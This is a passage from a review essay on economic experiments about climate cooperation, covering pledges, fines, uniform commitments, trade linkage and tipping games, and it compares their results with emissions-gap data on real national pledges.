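The rule against reductions again made people start low, but later gains made up for the low start, so the rule neither helped nor clearly harmed cooperation overall. Gallier and colleagues had simulated groups in which half the players were free riders and half were conditional cooperators. The rule left total giving unchanged in these simulations if conditional cooperators began at about 41% of their usual level. The real players began close to this, at 45%.

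Splitting a round into five decisions nearly doubled contributions. Players with a single decision risked 46 units at the start. Those with five risked only about 18 in their first decision of an average round and added more if the others had done the same. People react more strongly to being exploited than to having exploited others. In groups with one decision a round and no restrictions, players who had given more than the others cut their next contribution by 17 units, while players who had given less raised theirs by only 6. Small steps keep players' contributions close together, so players are disappointed less often.

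Gallier and colleagues regard this as support for more frequent climate commitments. However, the experiment changed more than frequency. Players could not take back what they had already given within a round, so groups with five decisions were dividing one budget into small irreversible payments. A country that revises its pledge every year instead of every five years does not necessarily make such payments, since it may revise the pledge without having cut any emissions.

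Another way to make a start less risky is to begin with contributions that mostly benefit the contributor. Countries could first cut short-lived pollutants such as soot, which also harm people near the source, and move on to carbon dioxide once they trust one another. *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with pledge-and-review in a laboratory experiment. Neither improved cooperation, and the easier start did not build greater trust, although Cherry and colleagues suggest that pledge-and-review can act as a safeguard. The easier start probably failed because people learn little about one another from it, since someone who contributes when it benefits them may still stop when it doesn't.

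### The closest match to the Paris procedure

Taking stock and pledging again comes closest to the procedure in the Paris Agreement. Countries assess their collective progress every five years and then submit new pledges, which are supposed to be more ambitious than the old ones. The agreement also allows for some approval and disapproval, since experts review whether each country has achieved what it pledged, and countries take part in what Article 13 calls a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Countries do not grade one another, however, and the experts' findings do not directly change any country's payoff.

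The veto is the feature that least resembles the Paris Agreement. Harstad defends the comparison by pointing out that global climate treaties need consensus. In 2009, the Copenhagen conference could not formally adopt its accord because Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few others objected. But this veto affects whether a treaty is adopted. Under the Paris Agreement, each country determines its own contribution, and one country's objection does not release the others from their pledges or stop them from acting. Lippert and Tremewan conclude that the Paris procedure may be useful even without uncertainty, but the benefit they found depended on players being able to cancel a bad deal and rely on a good one.

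Barrett and Dannenberg therefore provide the most relevant evidence on the effect of expressing judgment. They found that grading increased contributions slightly at best and found no sign that it did harm. They recommend combining review with other measures instead of abandoning it.

The ratchet experiments tested a stricter rule than the one in the Paris Agreement. In the laboratory, the computer rejected any contribution below the previous one. The Paris rule applies to pledges rather than contributions, and nobody enforces it. Alt and colleagues report that by the Glasgow conference of 2021, more than half of the updated national pledges did not meet it. Governments that expect no penalty for breaking the rule have less reason to start low than the laboratory players had, but the rule also does less to raise their later pledges.

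None of these experiments isolates the effect of the stocktake. That would require comparing groups that review their progress and pledge again with groups that pledge only once, under the same rules and with the same information about past contributions. In the ten-round climate games with a second set of pledges, every group that could pledge did so twice, so the effect of the second pledge remains unknown.

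## Penalties, common commitments and trade sanctions

Grades left players' earnings unchanged and had little effect on what they gave. Penalties take money from players who fall short, so they should be harder to ignore. Results from penalty experiments vary widely, depending largely on who decides what a player owes and whether players can opt out.

### Fines for breaking a pledge

Del Ponte and colleagues added fines to pledges in an online experiment with 371 participants from the National University of Singapore, who played 18 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 per unit unless a disaster struck. Production represented emissions, so cooperating meant producing less. All three players faced the same chance of disaster,

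(total production / 100)²,

but the computer drew separately for each of them. A player who suffered a disaster earned nothing that round.

If each player produces q units, each can expect to earn 12q × [1 − (3q / 100)²]. This is highest when q is 19.2, which gives a 33% chance of disaster and average earnings of 154. But a selfish player ignores the risk that extra production creates for the others. If two players produce 19.2 each, the third does best by producing about 33, which raises that player's expected earnings to 194 and lowers the others' to 111 each. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone produces 25.8 units, disaster is 60% likely and average earnings are 124. The paper gives the same two production levels, 19.2 and 25.8.

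The first three rounds were the same for everyone and measured how much people produced without any agreement. In four of the six treatments, players then pledged an upper limit on their production for three rounds at a time. The group accepted or rejected the pledges by majority vote, with up to three attempts, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. In two of these treatments, members paid a fine of 8 for every unit above their pledge, and all members shared the revenue equally. Three of the six treatments also included peer evaluation. After each round, a player could take up to three reputation points from one group member and give them to the other. The experimenters had a tree planted in the name of whoever finished with the most points.

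The fine was large enough that if all three players had joined and pledged 19.2 units, none would have gained by producing more. When everyone produces 19.2 units, one more unit earns its producer 5.33 on average and reduces the other two players' combined earnings by the same amount. A member who exceeded a pledge by one unit paid 8 but got a third of it back, so the net fine was also 5.33.

| Treatment | Average production | Average pledge | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier production | Pledges kept |
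|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | | | | |
| No pledges, evaluation | 23.2 | | | | |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges, evaluation | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges, fines | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines, evaluation | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Fines made players keep their pledges more often but did not reduce production. The average pledge was close to 25.8 units, the amount selfish players would produce, and about two units above actual production. Most members pledged no less than they had produced before there was an agreement, so they could keep their pledges without producing less. The differences in production between treatments could easily be due to chance. None of the four treatments with pledges had lower production than the treatment with neither pledges nor evaluation, so a larger experiment would probably not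 have found a substantial benefit.

Players could avoid the fine by pledging a high limit or by not joining. If the other two have bound themselves to 19.2 units, a player who stays out can produce 33 without being fined. In theory, players would therefore free ride by not joining rather than through their production choices, but most joined and pledged high limits. Fines and evaluation may have made pledges weaker. A third of pledges were below the player's earlier production when there were no fines or evaluation, compared with 13% when there were both. The separate effects of fines and evaluation on pledges and joining are not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

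Peer evaluation failed even though players gave fewer points to those who produced more. Players did not reward tighter pledges, and those who lost points did not respond by producing less.

### Fines that players cannot avoid

Penalties have worked better when players could not choose their own obligations. One such penalty is peer punishment, in which players see what everyone gave and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. According to Del Ponte and colleagues, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) found that this tends to raise contributions. Players have no formal obligation, because each decides afterwards which contributions were too low. Nobody can stay out, and a free rider gains nothing by having promised little. Masclet and colleagues found that disapproval alone raised contributions only briefly, while punishment that cost players money had a more persistent effect.

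The weakness of peer punishment is that someone has to pay for it, so a selfish player would leave punishing, like contributing, to others. Del Ponte and colleagues doubt that governments would readily impose costly measures such as trade sanctions on countries that miss their targets.

An automatic fine avoids this problem. Tyran and Feld tested such fines on 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), and published the results in 2006 as *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*. Groups of three played a one-shot linear game in which each player had 20 points and every point contributed returned half a point to each member. Anyone who contributed less than all 20 points paid a fine. Before any fine, a player earns 10 points more by keeping everything than by contributing everything, so a fine of 14 should deter selfish players and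 a fine of 4 should not.

The experimenters set the obligation and the size of the fine for all students. They imposed the fine on some students, while others voted in groups of three on whether to adopt it. If two players voted for the fine, it also applied to a third who had voted against it.

| Fine | Average contribution when imposed | When adopted by vote | When rejected by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
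| None | 30% | | |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The large fine almost eliminated free riding. The small one had no clear effect when the experimenters imposed it, but players gave much more when their group had adopted it by vote. The tendency of cooperative people to vote for fines does not fully explain this, because even players who had voted against the small fine gave 68% when their group adopted it and 23% when it did not. Those who had voted for it behaved much the same way.

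The vote seems to have worked by changing what players expected of one another. They expected the other two to give about 25% of their points if neither had voted for the small fine, and about 95% if both had. A vote for the fine therefore acted much like a believable pledge to contribute, even though the fine was too small to make contributing worthwhile.

These figures overstate the benefit of voting, because some groups rejected the fines. Across all groups that voted on the small fine, contributions averaged about 47%, compared with 38% when the experimenters imposed it. For the large fine, the average was about 76% with a vote and 93% without one. Voting can make a weak penalty more effective, but it also lets groups reject a strong one. Del Ponte and colleagues report that later experiments with small fines adopted by vote had mixed results. In *State or Nature?* (2014), Kamei, Putterman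 and Tyran let groups design their own fines, and found the schemes popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost.

Players can also put up a deposit and lose it if they do not comply. This makes the penalty easier to enforce, because nobody has to collect money from an unwilling player. Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested deposits in an experiment that Del Ponte and colleagues describe. The agreement set the obligation, and each player chose whether to join. In one treatment, the agreement took effect only if everyone joined, and contributions rose significantly. In another, a majority was enough. Requiring everyone to join removes the reward for staying out, because a single refusal cancels the agreement and leaves no contributions to free ride on.

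An unavoidable fine could also solve the problem of an uncertain threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 game with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, a player gained €0.80 on average by withholding an expensive chip when everyone else contributed fully. A slightly larger fine on each withheld chip would make full contribution a Nash equilibrium. With a fine above €0.95, players would earn more by contributing, no matter what the others did. Someone else would have to set each player's required contribution, since players could again choose low targets for themselves.

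### One commitment for everyone

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, looked for a way to make players want demanding obligations. They recruited 500 participants in Munich and had groups of four negotiate before playing a linear game. In the main treatments, the four players had different amounts of money and benefited differently from contributions. Each first decided whether to join the negotiations. Those who joined then had three minutes to exchange proposals, under one of three rules:

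- With separate commitments, players each chose an amount for themselves.
- With a list, players proposed an amount for every participant, and the list took effect only if all of them accepted it.
- With a uniform commitment, players each proposed one minimum for all participants, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone who had joined.

In some treatments, the computer made players contribute at least what they had committed to, while in others they could give less. Players who stayed out could always give any amount.

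The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the total that was best for the group. These averages include players who stayed out of the negotiations.

| What players negotiated | Different players, enforced | Different players, not enforced | Identical players, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate commitments | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| A list of amounts | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| A uniform commitment | 83% | 52% | 57% |

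The result for separate commitments agrees with Del Ponte's. Even perfect enforcement raised contributions only from 34% to 45%, because players who chose their own commitments often chose low ones.

A uniform commitment changes what a player gains by offering more. Suppose each unit contributed returns 0.4 to each player. A player who raises a separate commitment by one unit contributes 1 more and gets back 0.4. But if all four players have joined a uniform commitment and this player has made the lowest proposal, raising it by one unit makes all four contribute another unit, so the player contributes 1 more and gets back 1.6.

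A high proposal is also safe because the lowest one applies, as in Alt and colleagues' experiment. A selfish player can therefore propose the level they would like everyone to meet. When all four players joined enforced negotiations, they committed to 96% of the total that was best for the group.

Lists of individual contributions often failed because players could not agree on who should give what. Only 43% of negotiations over enforced lists ended in agreement, although the accepted lists came to 87% of the best total. Most participants said afterwards that they had not needed more time, so lack of time was not the main problem. Every player preferred a list in which the others gave more, and no list that was best for the group gave all players equal earnings. When players were identical, equal shares were an obvious solution, and lists did as well as uniform commitments.

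Uniform commitments are vulnerable to low participation, because players who stay out still benefit from what the members give. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' game, the richest player would earn 245 if all four joined and gave 75 each, but 296 by staying out while the other three committed to 80 each. Yet 82% of players joined the negotiations over enforced uniform commitments, about as many as joined those over separate commitments. When the players were identical, only 63% joined, which helps explain why uniform commitments did less well there.

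Without enforcement, selfish players should have given nothing under any of the rules. Uniform commitments nevertheless raised contributions to 52%, more than separate commitments or lists achieved with enforcement, but well short of the 78% players had promised. Players changed partners every round and played only five times. In the ratchet experiments, where the same groups stayed together for longer, contributions under a nonbinding minimum declined.

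Del Ponte and colleagues point out that Schmidt and Ockenfels did not test a version of the game without commitments. Their experiment can therefore rank the three rules, but it cannot show how much any of them added to contributions compared with no commitments. The ranking is fairly secure for players who differ. With enforcement, players contributed about 29 units more each under uniform commitments than under separate ones. That difference is seven times the standard error, although each of these treatments had only six separate pools of players.

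The rule that the lowest proposal applies would also be harder to use in a large group. If each player has a 10% chance of proposing nothing, a group of four has a minimum of zero about a third of the time, and a group of 20 does 88% of the time. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognize this problem and suggest that a few large economies could begin with a common carbon price, then use trade measures and financial support to bring in others. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that small groups often came close to the best total when every player had to join negotiations over the lowest common denominator.

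In theory, a binding uniform commitment would also work when the threshold is uncertain. In the 2012 game, an expensive chip cost a player €1 and returned only €0.20 to that player once the total had passed 100. If all ten players had to contribute the same minimum, raising it by one chip would add ten chips to the pool. Each player would pay €1 and get back €2, so even selfish players would want to contribute everything. None of these experiments tested a uniform commitment with an uncertain threshold, and the argument depends on all ten players taking part.

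### Linking contributions to trade

Countries can use trade to penalize those that stay outside an agreement. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and charge tariffs on imports from all other countries. In his model, non-members agree in advance not to retaliate. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue that this promise is not credible, because a country facing a tariff does better to impose one in return.

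If outsiders retaliate, linking trade to contributions can help only when free trade with everyone is worth more to a country than free riding. Even then, a country gains by contributing only if enough others do. In a group of N players, the number of other contributors must exceed

(N − 1) / 2 + gain from free riding / (2 × value of free trade with one partner).

This is always more than half of the other players, so a player who thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of contributing will not contribute. In theory, linking at best turns a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, and the group can still end up in the bad equilibrium.

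Barrett and Dannenberg tested trade sanctions with students at two German universities. Groups of five played 25 rounds, and each player decided in every round whether to contribute. In the ordinary game, players traded freely whether or not they contributed, and a player always earned 3 tokens more by keeping the money than by contributing. In the linked game, contributors and noncontributors lost the benefits of trading with each other. Free trade with one partner was worth 3 tokens in some treatments and 1 in others.

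| Earnings in the linked game | No others contribute | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 3, player contributes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade worth 3, player does not | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Trade worth 1, player contributes | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Trade worth 1, player does not | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When trade is worth 3, a player is better off contributing if at least three others do. When it is worth 1, a player is better off contributing only if all four others do.

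Every group played five rounds of the ordinary game, then voted on whether to link the games before each of the remaining four sets of five rounds. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote linked the games, and nobody had to contribute. Under the multilateral rule, linking required three votes when trade was worth 3 and four when it was worth 1. Those who had voted for it then had to contribute in all five rounds. The required number was just large enough to make contributing the better choice for everyone else. Each combination had 20 groups.

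| Value of trade and voting rule | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Players who contributed after the last vote, linked groups | Players who contributed after the last vote, unlinked groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 3, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| 1, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| 1, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% | 25% |

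Under the unilateral rule, groups tried linking sooner but more often failed to coordinate. When trade was worth 1, all 20 groups tried linking and fewer than half succeeded. After failing, groups either failed again or gave up on linking in 15 of 18 cases. Under the multilateral rule, some groups were slow to link, but those that linked almost always cooperated. Groups earned more under the multilateral rule when trade was worth 1. When it was worth 3, average earnings did not clearly differ, but the least successful groups did better under the multilateral rule.

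This success depended on the commitment. In another 40 groups, players needed the same number of votes to link but did not have to contribute afterwards, and they did no better than under the unilateral rule. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022), concludes that success requires a majority to both agree and commit. Without commitment, a vote only expresses a preference and does not give the other players the reason to contribute that they get when voters commit themselves.

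Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar design in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It bans members from trading the chemicals it controls with nonmembers, and it could take effect only once enough countries had joined. They cite Ulrich Wagner's finding that the trade ban led countries to join when others did.

### Sanctions that also hurt those who impose them

A threat of sanctions works only if others believe it, and a trade sanction hurts both sides once the other side retaliates. Suppose that trade with each partner is worth 3 tokens and that two of the five players contribute. When tariffs end trade between the two groups, each contributor loses three partners, or 9 tokens, while each noncontributor loses two partners, or 6 tokens. The contributors would have good reason to call off the sanctions, and the noncontributors would have little reason to give in.

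The threat of tariffs is more credible when most players contribute. If four of the five players contribute, tariffs cost each contributor 3 tokens and the fifth player 12. The four would earn 20 tokens each if they tolerated the free rider, 17 with tariffs in place, and 22 if the fifth player began to contribute. Tariffs are therefore worth imposing if they are likely to persuade the fifth player to contribute soon. Once it is clear that they won't, the four would do better to drop the tariffs.

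Players in the experiment never decided whether to impose tariffs. Once a group had linked the games, the computer calculated earnings as if contributors and noncontributors had imposed tariffs on one another. The experimenters also assumed that trade would remain free if the group did not link the games. The results show that players respond to a trade penalty they cannot avoid, but not that governments would impose one or that a failed attempt at linkage would leave existing trade unharmed.

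Peer punishment has the same weakness in theory, although people in the laboratory often punish others at their own expense. Automatic fines and deposits avoid this weakness only because the experimenter enforces them. Countries would need to give someone that power or hand over their deposits in advance, and a country that expected to miss its target would have little reason to do either.

### Technologies that spread by themselves

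Some technologies become worth adopting once enough others use them, in which case nobody has to punish those who refuse. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, call this a tipping game. No player wants to adopt until the number of adopters passes a tipping point, after which all do.

Oil tanker standards are a real-world example. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the success of MARPOL, an agreement to limit oil pollution at sea, partly to the growing value of its technical standard for tankers as more countries adopted it. Coastal states also had their own reasons to bar non-compliant tankers from their ports, so it was in their interest to enforce the exclusion.

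A technology standard may cost more than the cheapest way of cutting pollution. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore had groups of five choose between a prisoners' dilemma, which could pay more if everyone cooperated, and a tipping game, which made cooperation easier to sustain. Adopting the technology carried no extra cost in one treatment and cost each adopter 2 additional tokens in the other.

| Earnings | No others contribute or adopt | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
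|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma, player contributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prisoners' dilemma, player does not | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tipping game, player adopts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Costlier tipping game, player adopts | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Either tipping game, player does not adopt | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the tipping games, players who did not adopt gained nothing when others did, so they could not free ride. Adopting became profitable once two others had adopted, or three in the costlier version. Groups chose which game to play by majority vote before each of four sets of five rounds, and everyone saw how each member had voted. There were 20 groups in each treatment.

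When the technology carried no extra cost, 11 groups chose the tipping game at the first vote and the other nine switched to it at the second. No group switched back. When the technology carried the extra cost, all 20 groups began with the prisoners' dilemma and ten never left it. Only nine chose the tipping game at the last vote.

The groups that stayed with the prisoners' dilemma were aiming for 10 tokens a round, but cooperation soon declined. In the treatment with the costlier technology, 62% of players contributed in the first round, but only 5% of those still playing the prisoners' dilemma did so in the last. These players earned about 5.5 tokens a round over the last five rounds, while full adoption paid 8. Whenever a group played the costlier tipping game, every member was adopting the technology by the end of that set of rounds.

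Groups that kept choosing the prisoners' dilemma might have differed from those that switched to the costlier tipping game, but there is some evidence that they would have gained by switching too. In the groups that switched, 75% of the players who had voted against the move earned more than before. This evidence is weak because there were only ten such groups.

Groups were more likely to try the tipping game after a bad experience in the prisoners' dilemma. Groups that had cooperated somewhat better in the prisoners' dilemma were more likely to stay with it, and so missed out on the higher earnings from switching. Expectations also affected the choice. In groups that never tried the costlier tipping game, players expected the others to be about as cooperative in either game, although coordination succeeded for nearly everyone who tried it.

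## How far the results carry to governments

Most participants in these experiments were students deciding how to spend a few euros. Applying the results to governments means assuming that negotiators would behave much as students do, that larger stakes would not change their behavior, that the payoffs in the games resemble those that countries face, and that a difference between two treatments would also appear outside the laboratory.

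### Players who act for others

Negotiators are more experienced than students and act on behalf of other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of acting for others with 630 students at five German universities. Each group played the 2008 game three times, with a 90% chance of loss and a threshold of half the group's money. There were three treatments of 15 groups each. Groups had six players in the first treatment and 18 in the second. In the third, 18 players formed six "countries" of three, and one member of each country decided what all three would give. The computer picked these representatives at random for the first game, and the countries voted after each of the first two games on whether to keep them.

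In the first game, 60% of the groups of six reached the threshold, compared with a third of the groups with representatives. Chance would produce a gap that large about 27% of the time. But the representatives also gave less relative to the threshold, and chance would produce that difference only about 2% of the time. The computer had picked the representatives at random, so their role probably caused them to give less.

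Elections then favored players who gave less than a fair share. The representatives who won re-election after the first game had given less than those who lost. After the second game, players who had promised voters they would give less than others were more likely to win. Once elected, they gave less than representatives who had promised to be fair.

By the third game, however, fair representatives had learned to make up for the selfish ones. Ten of the 15 groups with representatives succeeded in that game, compared with 13 of the groups of six and seven of the groups of 18.

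Iris, Lee and Tavoni (2019) also had teams elect delegates to play a threshold game and found that delegation slightly reduced contributions. Messages from teammates reduced them further, because delegates tended to follow whichever teammate suggested giving less.

Representatives seem to make cooperation somewhat harder. Milinski's players always knew the threshold, so his experiment cannot show whether representatives respond to an uncertain threshold the same way other players do.

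### A mock United Nations conference

In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) moved further from the laboratory by holding six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland. The 120 student delegates had prepared for almost eight hours on average and represented ten parties, including the United States, China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia.

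At each conference, the organizers randomly divided the delegates into two committees. One committee agreed on a nonbinding goal for world emissions, and each country then chose its own cuts, much as under the Paris Agreement. The other negotiated a uniform carbon price for all countries that voted for it. Both the cuts and the price were binding. Hofmann and colleagues assumed that emissions would grow by 40% in any country that voted against its committee's resolution.

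Emissions for 2030, 2040 and 2050 averaged about 20% below their 2010 level with a uniform price and about 5% below it with separate commitments. This agrees with Schmidt and Ockenfels's laboratory results on uniform commitments, but the evidence is weak. The difference was statistically significant for 2050 but not for the three years combined.

The committees with separate commitments also reproduced the gap between goals and pledges. Their goals were at least as ambitious as the other committees' resolutions, but the countries' own commitments added up to much less. The European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia went beyond the goals they had voted for. The United States made no cuts on average, and Saudi Arabia increased its emissions.

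Most of these commitments were close to the countries' real pledges, which Hofmann and colleagues take as a sign that the delegates took their roles seriously. But the delegates had researched their countries' positions, and the organizers offered a prize for a well-written and authentic position paper, so the delegates may have copied their governments' existing pledges. The match is therefore weak evidence of how real negotiators would respond to different rules.

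At the conferences, the delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia used a tactic that was hardly possible in the laboratory game. They offered to support the carbon price if the others kept it low, since a high price elsewhere would hurt their fuel exports. This may explain why 93% of countries supported the uniform price, while 80% supported the resolutions with separate commitments. The difference is statistically borderline, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, and the test assumes that the delegates were independent, although they had argued in the same room all day.

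The mock conferences could not test whether countries keep their pledges, because every commitment was binding.

### Larger stakes

Governments decide how to spend sums billions of times larger than the €11 available to students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Scale alone makes no difference in the model, because multiplying every cost, return and loss by a billion leaves the dividing line unchanged.

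How far the 2012 result carries to governments depends partly on the size of the loss relative to the cost of preventing it. In the 2012 game with an uncertain threshold, a loss a little over six times as large would have made full cooperation a Nash equilibrium. If a real catastrophe were that much worse relative to the cost of prevention, countries with similarly wide uncertainty about the threshold would face a coordination game, and the failure of the 2012 groups would be a poor guide to what they would do. Nobody knows the true ratio for the climate, and it probably differs between countries.

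People may also be more cautious when they have more to lose, but high stakes do not guarantee lasting cooperation. The borrowers in Sierra Leone risked losing access to credit, but their repayments declined during each loan.

### How countries' payoffs differ

In the laboratory, the people who pay to prevent a loss are the ones who would suffer it, usually within the hour. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacquet and colleagues (2013) that varied who benefited and when. Players had €40 to contribute from, plus another €45 that they would probably lose if the group missed the threshold. When successful players received the €45 the next day, 70% of groups reached the threshold, compared with 36% when they had to wait seven weeks. No group succeeded when the €45 went to planting trees, which would mostly benefit future generations. Many of the people who would benefit from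 emission cuts made today are not yet born, and that alone could make countries cooperate less than laboratory groups.

Countries also differ in the risk they face. In Burton-Chellew's experiment, 75% of groups succeeded when the rich players faced the higher risk, but only 13% did when the poor players faced it. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that rich countries see climate change as less threatening than poor countries do, which resembles the condition where fewer groups succeeded. It is unclear how much this matters, because Waichman's results for unequal groups were more favorable.

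Barrett and Dannenberg's players could try out the wheel that set the threshold, so they all knew the odds, and they knew the most they could lose. Governments depend on scientific reports for the odds, and according to Hurlstone and colleagues, people tend to underestimate high probabilities when climate reports express them in words such as "very likely". Governments also cannot put a firm upper limit on the damage. This second difference could help cooperation, because governments that feared an unlimited loss might each have reason to act whatever the others did.

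Players usually see exactly what everyone has given, while countries know much less about one another's efforts. In its *Emissions Gap Report* for 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2025. The estimate is 0.1 billion tons lower than for 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion tons, so UNEP cannot tell whether emissions rose or fell. Countries also have considerable discretion in how they count their own contributions.

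Poor information makes it harder for conditional cooperators to know whether others are doing their part, and it makes reputation matter less. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2006), which Hurlstone and colleagues also describe, players gave much more in rounds where others could see their contributions and later reward them than in anonymous rounds.

Unlike laboratory players, governments need a parliament's approval and have to worry that a successor will abandon the plan. UNEP's projections of future warming worsened between 2025 and 2026, and Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* attributes this partly to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and partly to a revision of past emissions data.

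Some differences between governments and laboratory groups favor governments. Governments can talk at length, offer favors on other issues and change course over decades, while most catastrophe games allow only numerical messages and end within an hour or two. In Bochet's linear public goods game, free conversation raised contributions far more than numerical messages did. Since only some of the differences favor governments, diplomacy could do better or worse than the laboratory results.

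### What ten groups can detect

Many of the catastrophe experiments had about ten groups per treatment. If seven of ten groups succeeded in one treatment and three of ten in another, researchers would not normally call the difference significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. But the results would be compatible with a true difference in success rates of anywhere from about zero to 67 percentage points, so they would not show that the treatments are equally good.

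If the true success rates in two treatments were 70% and 30%, an experiment with ten groups per treatment would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To find it 80% of the time, researchers would need about 28 groups per treatment, or 560 people in total with ten per group. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, they would need more than 100 groups per treatment.

Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. With ten groups per treatment, the number of successful groups must differ by at least five, and usually six, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 40 percentage points, or four groups in ten, only experiments that overstate it will reach significance.

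Small samples are a serious problem for the evidence that pledges help groups reach a known threshold, which comes from 20 groups with pledges and 20 without. They matter much less for the main 2012 finding, because 18 of 20 groups reached a known threshold, while only four of 20 gave enough to have any chance of reaching an uncertain one. The amounts groups gave are also more informative than a count of successes. In the 2014 experiment, every group with a threshold range of 10 chips gave more than every group with a range of 20.

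The mock conferences had only six pairs of committees, the fewest with which their two-sided test can reach significance at the 5% level. Even with six, every pair must differ in the same direction for a significant result.

Even a precise success rate would leave the outcome of real negotiations uncertain, because there is only one world. If each group had a one-in-five chance of success under certain rules, ten groups in a row would still fail about one time in nine.

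### Differences between treatments

An experiment can be useful even if it does not predict how much governments will give, as long as whatever raised contributions in the laboratory also raises them among governments. This is a weaker assumption, because students could be more or less generous than negotiators and still respond to a change in the rules in the same direction.

The experiments give some support to the assumption that the direction of an effect carries over better than the level of cooperation. Success rates in the 90% version of the 2008 game ranged from half of the groups to all of them, so the level of cooperation does not carry over reliably even from one group of volunteers to another. An uncertain threshold has usually reduced giving, though by very different amounts.

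The mock conferences suggest that the advantage of uniform commitments holds in a more realistic setting. There is no comparable test for threshold uncertainty, because nobody can tell half of the world's governments exactly where a tipping point lies and withhold that information from the other half.

### Testing the forecast against the record

In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg expected countries to pledge less than their climate goal required and perhaps to deliver less than they pledged. In 2016, Hurlstone and colleagues made a similar forecast about the Paris Agreement.

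The pledges that countries made for 2020 after the Copenhagen and Cancún conferences only partly fit the forecast. They fell short of what the 2 °C goal required, but in 2019 UNEP expected the G20 countries together to emit about a billion tons a year less than they had pledged. Some of the pledges required little effort, and UNEP expected several countries, including the United States and Canada, to miss or nearly miss theirs. The pandemic then cut US emissions by about a tenth in 2020, which took the country past its target of 17% below the 2005 level. Total emissions were therefore no higher than pledged, but this was due in large part to weak pledges and, for some countries, to luck.

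According to UNEP, the current pledges also fall far short of the cuts needed to keep warming below 2 °C, or to return it to 1.5 °C by 2100 after a temporary rise above that level. UNEP now considers such a rise unavoidable.

| Cut in world emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully deliver their new pledges | 5% to 8% | 11% to 15% |
| Needed to stay below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
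| Needed to return to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

By 2035, the pledges would achieve about half of the emissions cut needed to limit warming to 2 °C and between a quarter and a third of the cut needed for 1.5 °C.

Countries also seem likely to miss some of these pledges. The 2025 edition of UNEP's report, as summarized in Greentech Lead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, found that seven G20 members would probably meet their 2030 targets with existing policies, while another nine were off track or uncertain. The G20's combined emissions would exceed its targets by 2 billion tons, or by as much as 4 billion if countries that beat their targets can't make up for those that miss. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) adds that the countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve.

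The first part of the forecast has therefore clearly proved correct. The second part was wrong about the 2020 pledges as a whole but looks likely to be right about 2030, although countries still have time to change their policies.

Governments' climate pledges also differ from those in the experiment in that most of the shortfall comes from pledging too little rather than from breaking pledges. In the 2012 game with an uncertain threshold, full safety required 200 chips. Groups pledged 158 and gave 77, so broken pledges accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall. For the climate, Renewable Matter reports UNEP projections of 2.6 °C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies. Measured against a limit of 2 °C, inadequate pledges account for three quarters of the excess under current policies. The research group Climate Action Tracker, in *Warming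 Projections Global Update* (2026), projects 2.6 °C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7 °C under current policies, so broken pledges account for an even smaller share in its estimates.

Governments' behavior looks more like that in the experiment by Del Ponte and colleagues, where players mostly set themselves easy limits and kept them, than that in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. One reason could be that governments, unlike anonymous students in a one-shot game, expect to answer for a missed target.

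### Other explanations for the shortfall

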